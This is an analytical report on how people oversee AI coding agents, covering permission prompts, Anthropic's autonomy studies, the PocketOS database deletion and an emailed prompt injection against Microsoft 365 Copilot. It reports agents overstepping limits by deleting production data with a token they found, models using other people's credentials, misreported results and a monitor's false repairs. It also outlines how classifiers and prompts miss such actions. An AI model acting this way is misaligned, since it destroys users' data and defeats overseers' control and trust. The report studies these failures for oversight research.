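Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's log of times its agents overstepped. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on the same code, stored on the programmer's own machine, on a server shared with colleagues, or on both. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete those. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

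A *permission prompt* would have given the user a last chance to prevent this. Before an action, the harness displays the command and waits for the user to approve or refuse it. But a deletion command for the server looks much like one for the user's own machine, so the user would have had to read it closely.

An *always-allow rule* tells the harness to stop asking about a certain kind of command. Users can also write rules that block a command or require approval every time. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the product's manual, explains that blocking rules apply even in the mode that otherwise skips nearly all checks. A rule against deleting anything on the server would have protected the branches, if the user had thought to write one beforehand. Always-allow rules can permit much more than they seem to. For example, permission to run any Python program covers programs that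 delete files.

With *plan approval*, the agent first studies the code and writes a plan, which the user accepts, rejects or revises before the agent changes anything. If the plan had mentioned, in ordinary language, deleting branches from the shared server, the user would have been able to see the misunderstanding.

*Interruption* means stopping the agent while it works, usually to redirect it. It suits long tasks in which a mistake grows slowly, but it does little to prevent a single quick deletion. In a *takeover*, the user does the next part of the work, which requires knowing how far the agent has got and what it has changed.

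Rules set limits before the run, while prompts, interruptions and takeovers allow control during it. Plan approval comes between the two, after the user has given the task but before the agent acts on it. Claude Code combines these tools into modes. In manual mode, the agent asks before most edits, commands and network connections. In another mode it can edit files without asking, and in a third, meant for isolated machines, it asks about almost nothing. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. A programmer using Claude Code can change roles several times in an afternoon, because one keyboard shortcut switches the mode. The integrator decides which roles are available and which one a new user starts in.

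### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions from two sources. The researchers sampled 998,481 individual tool calls from the interface through which other companies build products on Claude. They also used data from Claude Code, where they could follow a session from start to finish. To protect privacy, they had Claude sort and label the material and worked with the totals instead of reading the sessions.

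People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

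Anthropic interprets the two trends as users changing their strategy as they gain experience. Beginners check every step before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but the trends are separate averages, so they do not show that the people who stopped approving are the people who interrupt. The most experienced users are also unusual. The figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the product had probably left well before then. Anthropic adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

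Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, in 12% it requested passwords or other access, and in 11% it sought approval for an action. The most common reason users interrupted, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% of interruptions, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 14%, users effectively took over, because they had enough to carry on alone or wanted to take the next step themselves.

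These pauses give the user control at moments the model chooses, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be pausing at the right ones. In the case of the branches, the agent treated a vague request as a clear one, so it saw no reason to ask. A model that pauses often can still fail to ask an important question, and the user cannot tell which questions it has not asked.

Anthropic concludes that an agent's autonomy is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". The model limits its own independence by asking questions, users loosen or tighten their supervision as they learn, and the product determines what supervision is possible and what happens by default. On this view, testing the model alone before release cannot show how autonomous an agent will be.

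A later change to the product supports the conclusion. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the setting. Anthropic has since changed the default, so most new sessions no longer start that way. An automated check, which also misses some dangerous actions, now handles some approvals. If Anthropic repeated the study today, it would presumably find many more beginners working without manual approval, even if their trust in the model had not changed. The 20% in the original study therefore partly measures how many new users had changed the setting.

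Anthropic was studying its own product, using its own model as the classifier and data that outsiders cannot inspect. It also used the results to advise lawmakers against requiring a human to approve every action. That advice may well be right, but an agent that works longer without stopping is also worth more to the company that sells it. Anthropic says three things shape an agent's autonomy, and it controls two of them in Claude Code. Its list omits the user's employer and the platforms, either of which can stop an agent by refusing it access.

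Figures from other companies' products are less certain. Anthropic estimated that a human was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. It checked manually and found that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so these are upper limits, though a customer may review the work later in a system that Anthropic can't see.

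### Inattention or sensible trust

Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in March 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97% in August. Users may be approving prompts without reading them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue, or they may have learned that the agent's commands are nearly always harmless and sensibly turned their attention elsewhere.

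A user's approval rate does not show how well they catch dangerous commands. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 prompts are for dangerous commands. A user who refuses exactly those 30 and a user who refuses 30 at random both approve 97%, but the second will stop only about one dangerous command on average. To tell the two users apart, one must know what share of the dangerous commands each refuses.

To measure this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks in a purpose-built environment, without telling them which behaviour it was studying. Partway through, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the routine one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

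Someone who trusted the agent for good reasons should still refuse a clearly dangerous command after reading it, so inattention explains the result better. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, and a person with nothing to lose might reasonably let a deletion through. That explains the low rate better than it explains the fall from 17% to 5%, since the environment was as artificial at the start of a session as at the end.

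There is also some evidence from real work. Anthropic re-examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval, a model acting as grader found a seriously harmful action, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly asked for. So users do let such actions through on real projects, but the flagged sessions are not typical, and the figure excludes harmful actions that users refused.

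The breadth of the rules people write suggests impatience with prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule allowing some system commands without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any command at all, and another 43% had almost equally broad rules for running programming languages. A user with well-founded trust might exempt only a few familiar commands.

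Users are much more critical of plans, and reject 39% of them. This is evidence against the view that users are generally careless. Plans are written in plain language and arrive when it is still easy to change direction. The two rejection rates aren't strictly comparable, though, because people may reject a plan simply to improve it, which few would want to do with a simple command such as one that lists the files in a folder.

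Reviews of agent-written code also show possible signs of fatigue. According to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026), a commentary on Claude Code's change of default, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied more than 11,000 such reviews and found that approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points and inline comments fell by 22% as people used the agents longer. Both trends would also appear if reviewers had correctly learned that the code was good, so this evidence has the same weakness as the approval rate.

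Better data would come from people working on their own projects. Researchers could measure how long users look at each prompt, since a careful user should slow down when a command is risky. With users' consent, they could plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands in real work. For users who no longer use prompts, researchers would want to know whether they interrupt before a serious mistake takes effect or only afterwards, and how many mistakes they never notice, because interruption rates alone don't show this.

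For now, inattention seems to explain how people handle individual prompts better than trust does, though trust may explain why experienced users abandon prompts and control the agent in other ways. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang et al., 2025) as evidence that experienced developers control agents by giving instructions, approving plans and checking results. Within Anthropic, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less was reasonable there if the agent needed less correction.

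### What a user needs in order to oversee an agent

Even an attentive user has limited time to review an agent's work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical employees half the working week. Employees have responded by building tools that make the agents' work visible. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, connects this to what he considers the central idea of cognitive systems engineering, that automation changes the kind of work people do instead of simply reducing it.

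Passi and Singh name four conditions for that work to succeed:

- *Knowledge* is an adequate understanding of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- *Observation* is seeing and being able to interpret its actions, including the intermediate steps.
- *Control* is the power to direct the agent, for example by limiting its tools and data or forbidding certain actions.
- *Intervention* is stepping in soon enough to stop, redirect or undo.

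Their "control" is narrower than Hollnagel and Woods's, which covers something close to all four conditions. Intervention depends on the other three, because a user with a pause button still has to recognise when to press it. Yet in the products Passi and Singh observed, companies put most of their effort into intervention and sometimes control. One reason they give is that a confirmation prompt is usually simple to add, whereas an account of the agent's work that users can follow takes careful design.

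Complete records do not provide such an account. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper, to name two cities.

The researchers did their own fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One task used videos of fruit flies exposed to a small light that went on and off. The agent had to average each fly's speed with the light on and with it off, and then average across the flies. It delivered a tidy file with values inside the accepted range. When the team checked its steps, they found it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average. The laboratory's lead researcher on the project, whom the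 report calls Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. Ryo quickly checked the labels with a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines on the plot rise and fall together, there is an error. But some errors leave the plot looking normal. Numbering starts at zero in the programming language Python and at one in MATLAB, so an agent that passes data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The plot helps with this kind of error only if the person reading it knows both how flies walk and how the two languages number data.

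These cases are convincing evidence for checking an agent's work afterwards, because Ryo's team caught errors that they would have missed by looking only at the final output. The cases are weaker evidence about supervision during a run, because the team ran agents under set conditions and then examined the results. The fieldwork doesn't establish how well a scientist would supervise a live agent under a deadline. The cases illustrate the framework of four conditions, but the fieldwork did not test whether users who meet all four prevent more failures.

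Knowledge may also be harder to keep than to acquire. Ferris and Bonilla cite a 2026 study by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete an initial task but reduced their understanding of the code. Most of the advantage disappeared when they later had to extend the work without an agent. A programmer who needs to take over in the middle of a run could have the same reduced understanding of the code.

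Users appear most attentive when approving a plan, but this control also has a weakness, because the agent can influence what they choose. *Who's Aligned to Whom* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial with 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. Each analysed data with a coding agent and recommended a policy. At each of four decisions there were two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The participants, who did not know this, chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their explanations.

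Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake in any single case. But the specialists would mostly have approved the opposite choice if the coin had landed the other way. In Ru's terms, they kept the final judgement but let the agent do part of the governing. A user who approves a plan may likewise have had little influence on what is in it.

### A healthcare platform built by agents

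An operator with no formal training in software engineering used coding agents to build and run a platform for note-taking, scheduling and payroll at a healthcare practice. She could not have written it herself. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her in June and August 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records, including decision logs and incident reports. She could not realistically review the code line by line, so her case helps show what other control a user can have.

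She developed her method through trial and error. At the start of each session, the main agent read a rulebook and the current lists of tasks and known problems. She described a feature, then approved or revised the agent's proposed approach. The agent wrote the code, which had to pass automated tests and a review by another agent that had not seen the development conversation. Next the change went to a private copy of the platform, where she could test it. It reached production, the live system the practice used, only if she explicitly approved it. The agents never had access to production data.

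For difficult decisions, she could put the same question to models from several companies, and each model answered without seeing the others' replies. At the end of a session, agents could propose lessons for future work, and she decided which to store for later agents to read.

The operator therefore delegated the writing and most of the technical review, but controlled what became permanent and what entered production. She did not need to follow every step as long as nothing important could happen without her approval at one of those two points. Her decisions about stored lessons also gave her some of the influence over later runs that a model developer has through training, although a written rule shapes a model's behavior less reliably than training does.

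The operator told Ferris and Bonilla, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." Her workflow included deliberately recreating a known failure to check that the relevant test caught it. Ferris and Bonilla also compared the checks she had accumulated with four security references that had not been used to build them, including well-known lists of software weaknesses and the security rule under US health-privacy law. The checks covered 69 of 84 items, or 82%.

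That is a respectable result for someone without training, but it only means that a relevant check existed for each of the 69 items, not that the platform was secure or complied with the law. The references are also public, so the models may have learned them in training. Some of the credit may therefore belong to the model developer rather than to the operator's way of working.

The worst problems were in the checks. Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit silently stopped running. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result, so if two of ten checks never ran and the other eight passed, it would show a pass rate of 100%. In the most serious incident, a monitor misclassified a long but legitimate job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

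The operator could readily judge anything she could try out, such as a scheduling page. For backups and audits she depended on reports from other software, and most of the clearest failures occurred in those two areas. Additional reviewing agents gave her more reports to evaluate, and they may have shared the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code, since they came from the same family of models. Leveson's requirement that a controller have an accurate model of the process applies to the checks too, so the operator had to know what each check had observed before she could draw a conclusion from it.

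The evidence comes from one operator and one platform, with no comparison to a platform built differently. Ferris and Bonilla caution that the operator helped create both the system and its safeguards, which may have made the interpretation too favourable. They don't claim that her method reduced the number of defects or that it would work for anyone else. The case is better evidence of how such safeguards fail, because a single incident is enough to show that a backup monitor can report success without a usable backup.

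### Who could steer the coding assistant

The following answers to the four questions apply to Claude Code running on a programmer's machine and connected to a shared server that holds the code. The server's operator is the platform.

| Party | Who set the goal? | Who could see what was happening? | Who could change or stop it? | Who could do so in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Gave the task, sometimes vaguely | Sees plans, prompts and output, but often has too much to read | Can refuse, interrupt, take over or write rules | Usually in time for a plan or a slow error, seldom for a quick command without a prompt |
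| Model developer | Trained the model's way of interpreting vague requests | Can study whole sessions in its own product, but mostly isolated tool calls in other companies' products | Can change the model's training | Only for later runs |
| Integrator | Chose the starting mode and the range of settings | Can record what the agent does, and usually studies it afterwards | Can build in prompts, blocks and automated checks | Yes, for actions it anticipated |
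| Platform | Set no goal for the run | Sees commands that arrive under the user's account, without the request behind them | Can refuse a command or require confirmation | Yes, if it has a suitable rule in place |

The user knew which branches they meant but had only a moment to notice the wrong command, if a prompt appeared at all. The server's operator could have refused the deletion but had no way to know that the user might not want it. The healthcare operator had better answers to the last two questions because she had taken on much of the integrator's job. She required her own approval before every release, so she did not have to spot a bad line of code within seconds. The automated repair needed no such approval, and it repeatedly acted on a false alarm.

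## The PocketOS deletion: one command through four companies

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, another small company, deleted the company's live database with one command. The agent had gained access through a token it found in a file, whereas the agents that built the healthcare platform never had access to production data. Four companies had a part in the deletion: PocketOS as the user, Anthropic as the model developer, Cursor as the integrator, and the cloud host Railway as the platform.

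### Nine seconds and a weekend

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Most of the public detail about the deletion comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which PocketOS founder Jer Crane posted on X the day after it happened.

PocketOS was using Cursor's coding agent with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. During a routine task in the staging environment, a separate area for testing changes, the agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that a key or password was not the one the system expected. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a *volume*, the storage where Railway keeps a customer's data. It needed an access token to do this, a digital key that lets software perform specified actions on a service. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created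 this token to add and remove web domains.

The agent sent the token, a `volumeDelete` command and the volume's ID to Railway's API, which software uses to give Railway commands. The API did not require confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the production data and, according to Crane, the backups.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. On Monday 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered it (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database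 gets their data*, 2026).

*AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes a 30-hour outage. In Crane's post, though, 30 hours is how long he had waited for an answer from Railway. His customers were working again by then, with large gaps in their records, and the missing data came back only on Monday.

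### What Railway confirmed

Railway confirmed the central facts a few days later. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog, Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that the agent had found a Railway token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume. He also acknowledged that the API had deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it, while Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion. Both points seem safe to accept, since Railway had no reason to invent them.

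Crane is the only source for the original error, the token's purpose and the nine seconds. Abdelwahab repeats that the agent chose deletion as a step towards fixing something unrelated. But Railway would normally have seen only the request, not the agent's reason for it, so he probably got this from Crane.

Crane wrote that every Railway token had complete authority and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed. A token could cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token could cover a single environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab conceded that the token creation process had not made the choice obvious.

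They also differ about the backups. Crane cited Railway's documentation, which warned that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab said that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway separately keeps off-site copies in case of a disaster. He didn't specify which copy Railway used to recover the data. Either way, PocketOS could not reach a recent backup when it needed one.

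Press coverage adds little independent evidence. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", which was a Saturday, and repeats Crane's description of the tokens as fact. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives the date as 24 April, which fits Crane's account. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. This is a serious gap because Cursor's records could show which files the agent opened and in what order.

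### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and published its reply. The agent wrote that it had guessed deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, without checking whether other environments shared the volume or reading Railway's documentation. It added, "I violated every principle I was given".

That last statement is too strong, because the one system rule the agent quoted only forbids destructive *git* commands that the user hasn't asked for. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. The deletion went against the rule's purpose but not its wording. Crane says PocketOS also had its own safety rules for the project, but he does not quote them.

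The agent's claim about what it had assumed is harder to check. A language model keeps no separate record of why it produced an earlier command. When someone asks, it writes a new answer based on the text of the session, and it is likely to apologize if the question is about a disaster. Its explanation may still be correct, especially if the session contains reasoning the model wrote before it acted, but it could write a wrong explanation just as fluently.

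A test of the same model illustrates the problem. The system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February 2026 report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a tool that returned 492 when the correct answer to a mathematics problem was 491. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. Researchers traced the computation and found that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier result had outweighed the tool's. They saw no need to assume that the model intended to deceive. Yet internal features associated with deception became active just after it wrote 491. The model seems to have represented its act as deceptive, although the cause was more innocent. The comparison is only suggestive, because the test examined internal signals during a mathematics problem, not a written explanation of a deletion.

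Futurism also cautioned that Crane's account relied heavily on the AI's self-diagnosis. The agent's motive matters little to who could have prevented the deletion, because Railway's API would have carried out the same request whatever the reason for it.

### The incident as a score

*A framework for describing interaction* (Lundberg and Johansson, 2020) presents the Joint Control Framework, which can be used to describe such an episode step by step. The framework focuses on the joints, the places and times at which people and automated systems exchange information or commands.

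An analyst first maps the processes involved and who is trying to control them. Here there were two, a test task and a live rental service. The agent was working on the test task when it acted on the rental service.

The analyst then places each exchange on one of six levels. The top two concern why something happens, the middle two what happens, and the bottom two how it happens. The last column gives examples from the PocketOS case.

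| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Frames | What kind of situation this is | "This volume belongs to staging" |
| 5. Effects | The overall purpose | Keep the rental firms running |
| 4. Values | Priorities and trade-offs | Finish the task or protect the data |
| 3. Generic | General plans and procedures | Fix an error by deleting something |
| 2. Implementations | Resources assigned to a plan | Use this token for this request |
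| 1. Physical | Particular objects and actions on them | The volume with this ID |

Finally, the analyst draws a *score*, a timeline with six parallel lines, one for each level. Marks on the lines show where a controller can receive information (a perception point, P), decide what to do (a decision point, D) and affect the process (an action point, A). In one of Lundberg and Johansson's examples, an air traffic controller reads an aircraft's position and call sign off a radar display (perception at level 1) and recognises that it is ready to land (a decision at level 6). The controller has to rely on training and experience to get from one level to the other. In another example, an operator supervising city drones sees congestion on a heat map and sets a limit on it. All three points are at level 4, so the operator has much less to work out.

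Lundberg and Johansson did not study PocketOS. In the timeline below, this report applies their notation to the deletion, with the marks in a column instead of on lines.

| When | Event | Points | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some time before | PocketOS creates an account-wide token and stores it in a file | D2, A1 | Both companies, but its purpose from PocketOS only |
| Friday afternoon | The agent meets a credential mismatch in staging | P1 | PocketOS |
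| Next | The agent takes the volume to be a staging resource | D6 | The agent's explanation only |
| Next | The agent chooses deletion as the fix | D3 | PocketOS and the agent's explanation |
| Next | The agent finds the token and uses it | P1, D2 | Both companies |
| Next | The agent sends the deletion command | A1 | Both companies |
| Within nine seconds | Railway's API accepts the token and deletes the volume | P1, D2, A1 | Both companies, but the nine seconds from PocketOS only |
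| Within ten minutes | Crane sees that the service has lost its data and alerts Railway | P5, A5 | PocketOS |
| By Monday | Railway recovers the data | A1 | Both companies |

Between the error and the deletion, no perception point belongs to a person, and none is at level 4 or 5. As far as anyone has reported, nobody weighed finishing a test task against losing three months of bookings. The most important mistake may have been at level 6, where the agent misjudged what kind of volume it was dealing with. But Railway received only level 1 information, a token and an ID, which didn't show that the agent thought it was working in staging. Railway lets customers separate staging from production, but its API did not use that distinction to check the command. A reply that the volume contained production data would have given the agent, or a person, a perception point at level 6.

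The D6 entry is the weakest in the table. It should be removed if the agent never considered which environment the volume belonged to, though the exchange with Railway would look the same. Lundberg and Johansson also had not tried the framework in a complete design project, and they developed it for operators at an interface, whereas the decisive exchange here was between two pieces of software.

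### Five changes that might have saved the data

We can compare the parties by imagining one change at a time and asking whether PocketOS would have kept its data. For each change, we can then ask who could have made it before 24 April and whether they could have known it was needed.

Crane could have chosen a token limited to a single project if he had realised that the option existed, but that might not have prevented the deletion. The limits Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens restrict where a token works, not what it can do. If PocketOS needed the token to manage the domains of its live service, even a token limited to one environment would probably have had to cover production, and could then have deleted the production volume. A token that could only change domains would have prevented this command, but Railway would have had to offer one. Abdelwahab mentions more detailed permissions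 only for outside applications that act on a user's behalf.

Crane had some reason to be careful with any token, but little reason to suspect that this one could delete a database. Railway knew what its tokens could do and, if Crane is right, customers had asked it for narrower ones. But even the company that issues a credential may not know everything it gives access to. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an unrelated attack on Railway in October. The attacker stole a credential intended only for building customers' software. Another internal system also accepted it, which let the attacker read information from other customers' builds.

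PocketOS could have kept a recent backup with another company, and Railway could have stored its customers' backups separately from the volumes they protected. A separate backup would not have stopped the deletion, but it would have shortened the crisis. With a backup from the night before, PocketOS would have lost less than a day of bookings instead of three months.

PocketOS could have known that it needed a separate backup, because the warning was in Railway's documentation, though Crane calls it buried. A company whose customers cannot work without its database has good reason to find out where the backups are and to try restoring one. Railway's off-site copies were not a substitute on the day, because Railway could not tell Crane for more than 30 hours whether they could help him.

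Only Railway could have added a delay to deletions made through its API. If the API had waited 48 hours, as the dashboard did, Crane would have had time to cancel the deletion, since he noticed it within minutes. The delay would have worked regardless of what the agent believed or how broad the token's permissions were.

Railway was also best placed to know that the change was needed. It had already built the delay for people who clicked the wrong button. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts relied on the API to act immediately, which is a real reason to treat API calls differently from clicks. But by April, Railway was encouraging customers to connect AI agents, and a mistaken agent is more like a person who clicks the wrong button than like a tested script. The chief executive seems to have missed the difference, having first said that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". Railway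 added the delay to the API within days.

Cursor could have built its harness to stop an agent from searching for tokens or using one that the user had not given it. Anthropic had publicly described such a check for Claude Code in March, a month before the deletion. In one of its examples, an agent hits an authentication error and searches configuration files for other tokens. The check blocks this because the tokens may be for a different task. It also ignores the agent's own messages, so the agent's arguments cannot lead it to approve an action.

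Cursor could have known about the danger, since according to Crane its documentation already advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy production environments. Crane does not mention whether his copy of Cursor was set to ask before running commands, which affects how much control he had. A prompt would have given him a chance to refuse, though people often approve such prompts out of habit.

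An automated check would probably have helped, though Anthropic's missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In many of the misses, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. In a later Anthropic test, the check blocked 89% of planted commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

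Anthropic could have trained Opus 4.6 to report the mismatch and wait. Before releasing the model, Anthropic had seen it find and use tokens, as it did in the first half of this incident. During internal use, an employee asked Opus 4.6 to submit a change to the code-hosting site GitHub, but the model was not logged in. It searched for a token and used one that it had identified as someone else's. In another case, it used a token for the messaging service Slack that it had found on the computer. Anthropic published both cases in the model's system card.

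The deletion was harder to predict. Anthropic had some evidence that Opus 4.6 was less likely to destroy things than its predecessor, because it was more cautious about destructive actions in more than a hundred simulated coding scenarios, some of which involved deleting data volumes. But Anthropic also had good evidence that the model used tokens it should not have used. Instructions reduced that problem in coding, and Anthropic changed Claude Code accordingly, but the change did not help a customer who used the same model in Cursor.

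A model that always stopped would have saved the data, but training can only make stopping more likely. Crane similarly argues that written instructions only advise the model, and that enforcement has to come from tokens and APIs.

### Why several sufficient fixes do not settle blame

Either a delayed delete or a token that could only manage domains would almost certainly have been enough on its own. A recent separate backup would have saved most of the data. The changes to the harness and the model would each probably have worked.

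This makes it hard to name a single culprit. If several parties could each have prevented the loss, each can truthfully say that another's precaution would have been enough. At Überlingen, too, either safeguard would have kept the aircraft apart. The test shows which precautions would have worked, but who should have taken them also depends on what each party knew, how burdensome the precaution would have been, and what the party had promised the others.

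Ram Varadarajan, who runs a security company, told Hackread that the question is why anyone gave an AI agent production credentials without a circuit breaker. That puts the responsibility on the user, but nobody gave the agent this token for its task. PocketOS was careless to leave it on a machine where the agent could find it, but didn't know what the token could do and had no control over the missing delay. Its clearest failing was not keeping a recent backup elsewhere.

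The automatic classification in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists "AI" as the main cause. Blaming the model is partly justified, because an ordinary script does not respond to an error by looking for somebody else's key. Yet a script with the same token and volume ID would have deleted the same data just as quickly. The database's categories also don't fit the platform well. It names Anthropic, Cursor and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, as developers and PocketOS as the deployer, while Railway's API appears only in a list of implicated systems.

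Crane considers Railway's failures arguably worse than Cursor's because they affected every customer with production data there. On the evidence, Railway had the easiest reliable fix and the clearest reason to adopt it. But it was not solely at fault, because its API carried out a command authorized by a customer's valid token, and the command would never have reached Railway if the agent had stopped to ask.

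There was a control gap during the nine seconds. Crane knew that the data mattered and that he had not asked for a deletion, but he did not know about the command. Railway could have held the command back but did not know that it was a mistake. Anthropic and Cursor had shaped the agent's behavior and set its limits beforehand, and there is no sign that either was monitoring it at the time. A second gap followed and lasted all weekend, because Crane knew exactly what had gone wrong but only Railway could repair it.

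Railway has since added a delay before backups are deleted as well, and promised to make the scope of tokens clearer. By September, it also offered users and agents a command that restores an earlier version of a database as a separate copy, leaving the original intact (*Changelog #0306*, 2026). These changes protect only Railway's customers. In July, a developer lost data in a case involving the database service Supabase, after the newer Claude Opus 5 mistook the live environment for the test one. Backups saved only part of the data, as Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame").

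## An email read by Microsoft 365 Copilot: whose instructions an assistant follows

The agent at PocketOS deleted a database that nobody had asked it to delete. Agents can also do harm by following instructions from someone not entitled to give them. In 2025, security researchers showed that an outsider could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, disclose a company's internal data by emailing an employee, who did not have to click on anything.

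### Four sources and one stream of text

The model developer influences a model through training, which sets its internal numbers before anyone uses it. Everyone else influences it through text. The integrator supplies standing instructions, the user types a request, and the harness adds whatever the agent fetches, such as web pages, files and emails. The harness joins all of this into one sequence, and the model works out what should come next.

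The sequence does carry labels. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, assigns each message a role according to whether it comes from OpenAI, the integrator, the user, the model itself or a tool. The application sets the roles, so a model cannot give a message more authority by relabelling it. But a label records the channel a message came through, not necessarily who wrote it. When a user pastes an article into a request, a stranger's words arrive under the user's label. The model also has to learn from training how much weight to give each label.

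Only the model is sure to receive the whole stream. OpenAI notes that users may not know about the integrator's instructions, and that integrators may not know about messages OpenAI has inserted. The model has no way to determine whether the integrator and the user are different people.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts this arrangement with how animals control their movements. Brains evolved to regulate behaviour, and they make predictions because this helps them do so. Fast loops in the spinal cord and brainstem keep a person upright, while slower ones control where the person goes. Each loop has its own internal state and corrects itself using the consequences of its actions. Engineers build AI agents in the opposite order. They first train a model to predict text, then surround it with software that turns its predictions into actions. The paper calls the boundary between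 the model and the software the Cartesian cut, after Descartes, who separated mind from body. The software handles permissions, memory, retries and stopping rules, and the model receives information about them only if the software writes it out as text.

An agent's rule against sending files outside the company may be just a sentence. Unlike a reflex, which corrects a falling person's posture directly, the sentence works only if the harness includes it and the model interprets it correctly and gives it more weight than any sentence that conflicts with it. Small changes in format or wording can change what the model does, and so can a new version of the model.

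The separation also helps integrators. An agent's actions pass through a narrow channel that software can parse, so an integrator can log them, restrict the agent's tools and isolate it from sensitive systems. If the harness blocks all messages to outside addresses, they stay blocked whatever the model has read.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that this boundary will weaken. As developers train agents on the results of long tasks, decisions about which tool to use and when to stop move from the harness into the model. That would shift control from integrators to model developers. The paper is a conceptual argument that relies on other people's experiments, so it explains why control through text is fragile but not how often such control fails.

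### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank the sources

Model developers train their models to rank instructions from different parties, since these can conflict. OpenAI calls integrators "developers", and Anthropic calls them "operators". The 2025 edition of the Model Spec sets out the following levels, from highest to lowest.

| Level | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec only | Do not give instructions for making weapons |
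| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or in its own messages | Comply with applicable laws |
| Developer | The integrator | Do not bring up other shops |
| User | The user, plus defaults that users or integrators can explicitly change | Book a hotel near the office |
| Guideline | Defaults that context alone can change | Avoid swearing, unless the user asks for a realistic pirate |
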